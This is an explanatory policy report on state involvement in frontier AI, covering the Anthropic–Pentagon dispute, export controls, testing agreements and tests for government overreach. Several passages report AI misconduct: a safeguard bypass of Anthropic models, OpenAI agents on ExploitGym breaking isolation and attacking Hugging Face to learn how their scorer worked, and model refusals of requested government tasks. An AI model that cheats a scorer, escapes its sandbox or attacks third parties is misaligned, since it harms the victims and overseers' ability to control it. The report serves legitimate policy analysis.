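# National security and government overreach in state involvement with frontier AI

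## How governments are involved in frontier AI

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time. The most familiar are the models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The companies that train these models, called developers, use enormous collections of text and other data. A single trained model can draft a letter, write software or summarise an intelligence file.

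The definition of frontier AI changes with the technology, so officials who want to regulate it need a way to identify it. For a while they mostly counted computing operations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described how American and European rule-makers had settled on the number of operations used to train a model, with 10<sup>26</sup> emerging as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Officials used this number as a proxy for what the model could do, which developers often learn only after training. In June 2026 the US government began measuring ability directly, at least for hacking. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a classified benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can count operations themselves before training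 starts, but they have to ask the government how their models do on the classified test.

Few companies can afford to compete. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and Belfield expected the largest training runs to cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions, which left perhaps five to ten companies of concern to governments. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, followed by xAI, Meta and Microsoft. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow Kat Duffy counted five major Chinese releases in about a month in early 2026, from Alibaba, Zhipu AI, MiniMax, ByteDance and Moonshot, most of them in forms that outsiders can easily adapt. With so few firms involved, a government can deal with each one individually, through a contract, a letter or a meeting, and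 may never write a general rule.

### Why states care about it

Cyber operations are the most immediate reason for governments to be involved. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the US government's June 2026 order against two Anthropic models to reports of a way around their safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the models' ability to find previously unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

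AI raises two different worries about weapons. One is that a model might help a malicious person build them. Belfield traced early frontier regulation to the fear of AI-assisted cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. The other is what armed forces themselves might do with AI. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how a military could use Claude to identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch the strike.

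Intelligence agencies already use frontier AI routinely. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

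Governments also involve themselves in frontier AI for the sake of economic power. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 set off what Duffy describes as a trillion-dollar market sell-off. In July 2025, Trump created a programme to sell American AI abroad as a package of infrastructure, tools and models. Foreign governments have noticed that such purchases make them dependent, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that "tech sovereignty" was a prominent concern at the G7 summit in June 2026. The commercial aim is in tension with the security one, since every foreign sale also gives a powerful model to someone beyond the reach of American law.

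### Five roles, and the law behind each

A government can be an AI developer's customer, tester, regulator, or funder or owner, or it can order the developer to supply something. Distinguishing these roles helps because conduct that is unremarkable in one can be alarming in another. For example, government customers who dislike a company's terms may stop buying, but the same officials need a different legal power and a much better reason to stop everyone else from buying too.

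Governments are customers of frontier AI companies. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. It wanted the companies to build "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision (CDAO, 2025). Such purchases are made under procurement law, which governs how agencies choose suppliers and agree terms with them. The government can bargain hard over those terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put an any-lawful-use term into its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the developer's own policy says. A supplier that objects can decline, but it loses the business.

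Procurement law also gives officials a stronger power. Two statutes let them exclude a supplier whose product might allow someone to sabotage or spy on government systems, through a formal finding called a supply-chain-risk designation. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code applies to the Pentagon's national security systems and concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also applies to other agencies and covers sabotage by "any person". The 2018 act normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, though an agency head can postpone both in an urgent case. Under either statute, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Duffy notes that lawmakers had foreign threats in mind, such as the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, and that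 the only public use of the 2018 act before 2026 was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties. In 2026 the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, an American company, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it could.

**Tester.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small federal office, tests models for dangerous abilities. Its power to do so comes from agreements with the developers. It signed the first two with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements allow evaluation before and after release, and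 developers may provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers see what the models can do without those restrictions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the government's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing or cover every frontier developer. Bills that would require testing before release have remained proposals. Executive Order 14409 added another voluntary channel, through which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive it.

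An executive order is the president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how they use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones, and a later president can cancel it. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI lasted until Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026 disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licence for new models. Even so, Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw it as a fundamental break with the previous hands-off approach.

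**Regulator.** A regulator's rules bind a company whether or not the company agrees to them. The plainest example is the European Union's AI Act, a published statute that applies to every developer above its thresholds. Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the closest tool the federal government has used is export control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology to foreigners. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, as it did to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Mayer Brown considered this a novel use of the law because Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

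**Funder or owner.** Congress must appropriate money for research and authorise federal lending. Existing examples are modest. Executive Order 14409 had the White House budget office look for grant programmes that could pay for AI tools to detect software flaws, and companies in the export programme get priority access to federal credit. Belfield proposed going much further, with a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models in heavily secured facilities. It would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb rival projects. Belfield argued that such a body would be more legitimate, and less prone to misuse, than either a Big Tech project or a purely national one. He put the cumulative investment behind a frontier training run in 2030 at hundreds of billions of dollars. Government ownership of the developer would also raise a constitutional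 concern, because the government would no longer face an outside company able to refuse its demands.

**Compeller.** The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders for national defence. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to "all lawful uses" of its models. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Act to make it provide its services without restrictions. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts in that dispute never had to decide whether a power to demand goods includes changing the terms on which a company offers them.

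### The agencies

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, a secondary name that dates from an executive order of September 2025 and now appears in court papers. The Pentagon is the largest customer in this report. Its National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

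The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, runs export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security. It also includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific body that develops measurements and technical standards and houses CAISI.

This arrangement combines roles that a cautious designer might have separated. A developer that gives CAISI a model with the safeguards off is giving it to the department that can later require a licence for that model. The NSA evaluates models for the whole government but belongs to a department that buys them. According to press reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026. There are sensible reasons to combine these roles, since few people understand these systems and duplicating teams would be wasteful. But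 a company deciding whether to volunteer for testing will reasonably consider what else the tester's department could do to it.

Several other offices are also involved, including the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (which defends civilian networks) and the National Cyber Director in the White House. They have not always agreed on who is in charge. Axios reported in June 2026 that the cyber director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while allies of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross had been too slow. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. Axios called the result a "shadow AI policy", made up of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards.

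Congress can replace that policy with statutes, hold hearings or withhold funding. Courts get involved when a company sues. The D.C. Circuit hears challenges to exclusions under the 2018 supply-chain law, while the federal trial court in Northern California took up Anthropic's case under the older supply-chain law.

### Timeline

- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon announces contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
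- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth orders the any-lawful-use term into Pentagon AI contracts.
- **27 February and 3 March 2026:** Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designates the company a supply-chain risk.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department places export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It ends them on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.
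- **August 2026:** The White House finalises its framework for reviewing new models. It had still not published the text by 13 October, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted.
- **27 August 2026:** The California court rules largely for Anthropic.
- **25 September 2026:** The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon. Anthropic asks the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.
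- **January 2027:** The Congress elected in November 2026 convenes, and control of it is due to change hands.

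## What counts as a national security reason

Officials cited national security for most of the government actions described so far, but the phrase has no single legal definition. Its scope matters because courts and legislatures tolerate measures taken against an enemy that they would resist if the stated reason were industrial policy or a contract dispute.

### Narrow and broad definitions

On a narrow definition, a measure serves national security when it protects the country against force or the threat of force. Force includes an invasion or a cyberattack that shuts down the power grid. Under this definition, a government can cite national security to keep a dangerous tool from a hostile state, guard the laboratories that hold it and prepare defences, but it needs some account of who might attack and how.

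The broad definition adds the things that make a country strong, such as a growing economy, reliable suppliers and a lead in important technologies. American officials of both parties apply it to AI. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal described a consensus that national security requires the United States to stay at the cutting edge. Their main example was the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that warned in 2021 that the country would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted.

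Very different policies can follow from that premise. Sitaraman and Pascal summarised a common argument that America needs its leading companies to beat China, so regulation or antitrust enforcement that slows them down endangers the country. They accepted that AI leadership matters for security but concluded that the government should own some AI infrastructure and regulate the industry like a public utility. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects to the premise itself. It argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat choices with several reasonable answers as questions of survival, and the case against regulation becomes nearly irresistible. AI companies have adopted the same language. Amazon told the federal government in 2025 that economic and security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets".

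Supplier reliability is a harder case. Armed forces that build a model into their planning have good reason to ask whether the company might withdraw it. Under the broad definition, this worry makes the company's terms a security matter, and officials can treat a refusal as a danger when it might only be a negotiating position. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, argued in *The Non-Proliferation Trap* that developers had helped make the Pentagon's action against Anthropic easier to justify by comparing AI to nuclear weapons for years. If AI is that powerful, the argument goes, an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to control it.

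Economic strength is a proper aim of government, and officials can pursue it by funding research, training engineers and choosing among suppliers, without calling anything a threat. The problem is citing a reason this broad to justify using a coercive power that lawmakers granted for enemies or emergencies.

### The Siracusa Principles

The clearest statement of the narrow definition comes from human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects free speech, fair trials and other liberties, allows states to limit some rights for the sake of national security but does not define the term. In 1984 a group of experts met in Siracusa, Sicily, to clarify when states may limit the rights in the treaty. The International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, co-sponsored the conference. The UN Economic and Social Council published the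 experts' conclusions in 1985 as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions*.

Under the Principles, a state may invoke national security only to protect the nation's existence, territorial integrity or political independence against force or the threat of force. Local or relatively isolated threats to law and order do not qualify. The state bears the burden of justifying any limit on rights and must use the least restrictive means that will achieve its purpose. It may not use national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits, and it may invoke national security only when people have adequate safeguards and effective remedies against abuse.

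The Principles are an expert reading of a treaty and do not themselves bind any government. The treaty protects individuals, so a company that loses a contract could not rely on it. The Principles are still useful as a careful definition, partly because they list public safety as a separate ground, which covers danger to people's lives or physical integrity and serious damage to their property. A government facing a danger that falls short of a national security threat may therefore still have a good reason to act, but it owes people the same safeguards.

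### The World Trade Organization panel

Trade law gives states more discretion. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a country depart from its commitments by taking action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. A country may do this during a war or "other emergency in international relations", among other circumstances.

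In 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Russian restrictions on road and rail freight crossing Russia from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia required the freight to detour through Belarus and banned some goods altogether. It invoked the WTO's security exception and argued that a panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, a third party in the case, also considered the matter unsuitable for judges. The panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (WTO, 2019), rejected both arguments but found for Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019), this was the first panel to decide whether it could review a national security defence.

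The panel divided the decision between the state and the judges:

1. Judges decide objectively whether there is a war or emergency. An emergency means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. The UN General Assembly had recognised by December 2016 that the situation between Russia and Ukraine involved armed conflict, so Russia met this condition.
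2. The state generally defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith. These interests concern the basic functions of a state, which are to protect its territory and people from external threats and to keep order at home. Relabelling an ordinary trade interest as a security interest would be bad faith.
3. Judges check that the measure has a plausible link to those interests. It fails only if it is so remote from the emergency that nobody could plausibly see it as protective.
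4. The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

The panel also held that the further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specifically a state must explain which security interests are at stake.

The panel supported its reading with the record of the 1947 negotiations. Some members of the American delegation wanted each country to interpret the exception for itself. A colleague replied that it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to let countries escape it on a "simple pretext" of national security, and that side won the vote. An American delegate then told the other countries that the exception had to allow real security measures but not those "which really have a commercial purpose".

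The test is easy to pass. Russia won even though it had described the emergency mainly through a hypothetical question about unrest in a neighbouring country, and the panel found its explanation only "minimally satisfactory". The ruling concerns trade between states, so it does not govern what the United States does to an American company. But it would be sensible to borrow the ruling's division of labour, in which officials have wide discretion over how to respond to a threat while someone else checks that the threat exists and that the response is related to it.

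### Securitisation

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked how an issue comes to count as a security issue in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, they kept the traditional link between security and survival but extended it beyond military affairs to the environment, the economy, society and politics. In their account, a leader presents something as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the leader can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow. They called this process securitisation and treated it as a "speech act", meaning that saying the words changes the situation, as making a promise does.

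*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, finds the same process in frontier AI. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart took on a national security mandate. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some of this attention, but is concerned that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms that outsiders cannot see.

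Securitisation theory explains how a claim succeeds, but a successful claim can be true or false. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarises an attempt to say when securitisation is morally permissible. Rita Floyd, a professor of international security, adapted the tradition of just war theory, and she sets five conditions for starting:

- There is an objective threat, sufficiently probable, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals.
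- Whatever is under threat deserves protection because it serves basic human needs.
- The people who declare the threat sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
- They expect the measures to do more good than harm, counting only the good of removing that threat.
- The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Once the measures are in force, they should address only that threat, do as little harm as possible and respect relevant human rights. They must end when the threat is gone. If they were unjust from the start, they must end immediately.

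Few real cases would pass. The criminologist Ian Loader, responding in the same symposium, quotes Floyd's admission that there may be no real-world example. He also doubts that officials would use the list, because they often deny that they are doing anything exceptional and they make these decisions in moments of excitement and anxiety. The list may therefore work better for judging officials afterwards than for guiding them at the time.

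### Why courts defer, and where deference stops

Judges often accept a government's account of a security threat even when they have doubts. This practice, called deference, has practical reasons behind it. Officials have secret intelligence and specialists who can interpret it. A threat may need an answer within days, while a lawsuit can take months or years. A judge who wrongly blocks a measure could contribute to an attack, and voters cannot remove a federal judge for the mistake. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that an outside board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny a civilian worker a security clearance. The Court considered it the executive's job to predict who might be a security risk.

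Deference covers judgements of that kind, such as how dangerous a product is or how an enemy might use it. Judges still decide for themselves what a statute means, whether it gives an official the power in question, whether the official followed the required steps, and what the constitution protects. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted the government's view that even peaceful training could help terrorist groups. But it added that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and did not defer to the government's reading of the First Amendment.

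Under the supply-chain laws, a court will rarely overrule an official's judgment that someone could sabotage a product, but it can more easily check whether the official made the written findings the law requires.

Judicial deference gives the government much more power under the broad definition of national security. If a technological lead counts as security, judges who defer on security will also defer on trade and industrial policy, where officials have far less secret knowledge to justify deference. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. For instance, independent researchers cannot check whether the classified benchmark for covered models identifies the dangerous ones.

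### What the evidence on AI supports

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sorts the reasons for treating AI as a national security matter into strategic competition, terrorism (including cyberattacks on critical infrastructure) and loss of control. In 2026 the evidence on cyberattacks and loss of control became much more concrete.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently and reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that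 the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a known flaw). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

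Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so some of the increase may reflect extra spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, which is heavily audited software, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that if such abilities became widely available, software owners would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

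There is also evidence that hostile states want these tools. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. This matters for the narrow definition because it identifies an attacker as well as a capability, though hacking for information falls short of force.

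The main evidence on loss of control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI allowed three outside investigators to examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the evaluation group METR, found that many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

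The investigators focused on about a week of activity and relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the enormous record. They did not examine how far the security breach went or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) noted that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that, according to OpenAI, the compromise of its infrastructure had continued beyond the period the investigators studied.

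The common security claims about AI fare quite differently under the narrow definition:

| Claim | Does it meet the narrow definition? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state or group could use a model to disable power, water or hospitals | Yes, if the damage would be comparable to an armed attack | Strong on writing exploits, weaker on defeating good defences |
| AI agents could escape control and cause damage on a national scale | Uncertain, because no enemy is threatening force | One serious break-in, far below that scale |
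| A supplier could withdraw a model that the armed forces need | Only if there is a real prospect of sabotage or of a cut-off that would leave the country exposed to attack | Varies with the supplier and the contract |
| A rival country could overtake American AI companies | No | Real competition, but no force or threat of force |

Loss of control is the most difficult of these, and the three frameworks give different answers. The Siracusa definition presupposes an enemy, and the Hugging Face attack looks more like the isolated threat to law and order that the Principles exclude, so it would fit better under public safety. The WTO panel's idea of essential security includes public order at home, which could cover a much larger incident of the same kind. Floyd's theory allows for threats that nobody intends, such as floods and pandemics, so agents that endangered a whole society could qualify.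 The July incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate to do things their developer never wanted, but it does not establish that they already threaten a nation's survival.

Even a claim that meets the narrow definition supports only some measures. The Mythos evidence, for example, is a good reason to be careful about who can use a model to write exploits, but it has little bearing on whether a company should lose unrelated contracts. Whether the threat is real is therefore only one of the six tests for overreach.

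### Acting before there is proof

A government that insists on proof of danger before acting may act too late. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state that suspends rights in a declared emergency must point to an actual or imminent danger, and fear of a potential danger is not enough. If officials applied that standard to every AI measure, they might have to wait until someone had used a model in a serious attack.

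By then, some useful options may be gone. In *Locked Down*, Leicht points out that users can train the safeguards out of a model once its developer has released it openly, and he expects today's most dangerous abilities to reach such models eventually. Nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the AI policy think tank IAPS urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the trend behind it as a security risk requiring urgent action. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the Hugging Face investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

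This is a strong argument for acting on probabilities, which the frameworks mostly allow. The Siracusa rule about imminent danger applies only to declared emergencies, while an ordinary limit on rights needs a pressing public or social need. Floyd asks for a sufficiently high probability of harm. She also believes that securitisation becomes a duty when ordinary politics has failed to deal with a real existential threat.

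Officials can also look for evidence before anyone attacks, for example by testing models on simulated networks, as AISI did with Mythos. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed another source of evidence, a legally required system for reporting incidents after a model's release, modelled on those in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. These measures take up some of developers' time and reduce their privacy, but they do much less damage than a ban if the threat turns out to be small.

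Mistakes in the other direction, toward unnecessary restriction, can last a long time. Leicht expects American restrictions to begin as overreach and soften under criticism, but to leave some restriction in place each time, because in every crisis people will be grateful that someone acted. An unnecessary restriction is also hard to expose, since officials can always claim that it prevented an attack. The WTO panel's sliding scale is a reasonable way to handle both risks. Officials could act on incomplete evidence, but the further they were from an actual attack, the more precisely they would have to say which ability worried them, who might misuse it and how the measure would help.

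## How to recognise overreach

A government can respond to a real threat and still abuse its power. Overreach is the use of state power that lacks legal authority, a real threat, an honest purpose, proportion, equal treatment, or reasons and review. Six questions help to find it:

1. Legal authority: which law allows this official to take this measure against this target?
2. Evidence of a threat: what harm do officials expect, who or what would cause it, and why do they think so?
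3. Honest purpose: would they have done the same if the stated reason had been their only one?
4. Proportion: does the measure reduce the threat, would a gentler one work as well, and is the protection worth the cost?
5. Equal treatment: do others who pose the same risk face the same measure?
6. Reasons with review: do officials explain the decision to its target, and can someone independent overturn it?

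This list is a synthesis, and no court or treaty uses exactly the same one. Much of it comes from the OECD's *Guidelines for Recipient Country Investment Policies relating to National Security* (2009). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote them to help governments protect their security while treating foreign investors fairly. They are based on non-discrimination, transparency, proportionality and accountability. The tests of legal authority and honest purpose are based mainly on *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The requirement for evidence appears in the OECD's guidelines and in the Siracusa Principles.

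The OECD's guidelines are not binding, and they leave each country to decide what its own security requires. They also concern foreign investment, so applying them to a domestic AI developer extends them beyond their purpose.

### Legal authority

An official who is right about a danger still needs legal authority to act. The Venice Commission considers unlimited executive discretion contrary to the rule of law. In the United States, the president's powers must come from the Constitution or from Congress, which is why the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel mills during the Korean War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concluded that federal agencies would need new legislation before they could require approval for frontier models.

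The clearest sign of overreach is an order that no law authorises. In February 2026 Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

Officials can also stretch a real statute to cover conduct it wasn't meant for. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's contract terms met the definition of a supply-chain risk under Section 3252. Judge Rita Lin disagreed because she read that law as aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the more broadly worded 2018 act, so it is important to check which statute officials are using.

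### Evidence of a threat

The OECD recommends rigorous risk assessment and a clear connection between the risk and the restriction. Officials could rely on test results, intelligence, an earlier incident or a sound technical argument. They can act before there is proof, as long as they identify the harm they fear.

A measure fails this test if officials have no evidence of the danger they cite, or only have evidence of a different one. The Pentagon justified the Section 3252 designation only with a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but it accepted that other companies' models carried the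 same technical risk.

The D.C. Circuit found ample support for excluding Claude under the 2018 act, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks government users requested. These incidents are evidence that a model may refuse to work when the armed forces need it, but much weaker evidence that the supplier would secretly sabotage it.

### Honest purpose

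The Venice Commission cites a Council of Europe rule that authorities may use their powers "solely for the purpose for which they have been conferred". American law has a similar principle. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court required agencies to give "genuine justifications" for important decisions and rejected contrived ones.

Officials rarely admit to a pretext, so judges have to look for indirect signs. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found several in the Anthropic case. The Pentagon produced the factual basis for the designation one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Its account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. The day after the designation became final, the official who had called Anthropic hostile told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a new deal.

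Any one of these signs could have an innocent explanation. Officials may hold a view before they study a question. In *Biden v. Texas* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted a decision that a department had spent six weeks reconsidering, even though the government had clearly wanted it from the start. Hostile remarks do not prove a pretext either. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an executive order that a government employees' union had challenged, despite hostile talking points, because the president would have issued it anyway for security reasons. The government must show that it would have made the same decision without the improper motive, not merely that it could have.

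### Proportion

The European proportionality test began in German law. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, found that by the end of the 1990s almost every effective system of constitutional justice had adopted it, with the partial exception of the United States. In its full form it has four steps:

1. Legitimacy: the constitution allows the government to take such a measure for this purpose.
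2. Suitability: the measure has a rational connection to its aim.
3. Necessity: the measure restricts the right no more than the aim requires.
4. Balancing: the benefits outweigh the cost of restricting the right.

A measure that fails on suitability or necessity is disproportionate, however valuable its aim, and the judge does not go on to the balancing step. European courts often leave out the first step. The tests of legal authority and honest purpose already cover that step, so the proportionality test needs only suitability, necessity and balancing.

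A ban on exporting a model that anyone can already download would probably fail on suitability. Withdrawing a model completely would fail on necessity if blocking one feature worked equally well. The OECD treats restrictions as a last resort and prefers agreements that reduce the risk without blocking an investment. In the Anthropic case, Hegseth made the legally required statement that no less intrusive measure was available. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show that the Pentagon had considered any such measure, even though it could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement.

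Balancing is the most controversial step because it requires a judge to compare things as different as public safety and free speech. Some critics fear that judges will let other interests override rights, and others fear that judges will take over policy. Stone Sweet and Mathews accept that the necessity and balancing steps openly turn judges into lawmakers. Finding overreach at the balancing step is therefore sensible only when the harms plainly exceed the benefits.

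### Equal treatment

The OECD recommends general rules that treat investors in similar situations alike. A government may single out one investment when general rules are inadequate, but its reasons should concern the risk that this particular investment poses.

The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013) illustrates overreach. In October 2009 the Treasury ordered Britain's whole financial sector to stop doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. Although the order was made under a statute and addressed a serious danger, the court struck it down by five votes to four. The majority considered it arbitrary to single out Bank Mellat, because the risk came from international banking in general and comparable banks posed it too. Ministers had also given Parliament a different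 justification from the one they relied on in court.

The four dissenting judges thought the Treasury had good reasons for leaving out other Iranian banks. Claims of unequal treatment often depend on disputed comparisons like this one. The digital rights group EFF, for example, objected that the June 2026 export controls covered Anthropic's models but not others with similar hacking abilities. That objection is sound only if the abilities were similar.

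### Reasons with review

The Venice Commission expects authorities to hear the people a decision affects, give reasons, and accept judicial or other independent review. The authorities need to answer only the arguments that decide the outcome. The OECD adds strict time limits and oversight by parliament, and wants a head of state or minister to make the final decision to block an investment.

Bank Mellat also won on this ground, by six votes to three. The Treasury had given the bank no warning and no chance to respond. The bank could sue afterwards, but the UK Supreme Court held that this was no substitute, because the order took effect immediately and seriously damaged its business.

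Advance notice also helps officials avoid errors. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. The company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how its technology worked if officials had asked first.

### Bad policies that are not overreach

A government can pass all six tests and still choose badly. It might sign a long contract for a mediocre model, or require every developer to file reports that nobody reads. Voters and legislators can correct such choices, and calling every waste of money overreach would weaken the idea. But a measure that restricts people far more than necessary is overreach even if the officials behind it meant well.

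An honest mistake is a decision that was reasonable on the evidence at the time but turned out to be wrong. It would be unfair to judge officials by facts nobody could have known, but they are more responsible for an error they could have avoided by asking the company a simple question. The mistake becomes overreach if they keep a measure after learning that its basis was false.

Under-regulation is the opposite failure. The Venice Commission says the rule of law includes a duty to enforce the law, and a government that ignores a serious danger also fails the people it should protect. Mark and Scher note that governments have often acted only after a catastrophe. The United States, for instance, created the Federal Aviation Administration after a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon. They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI.

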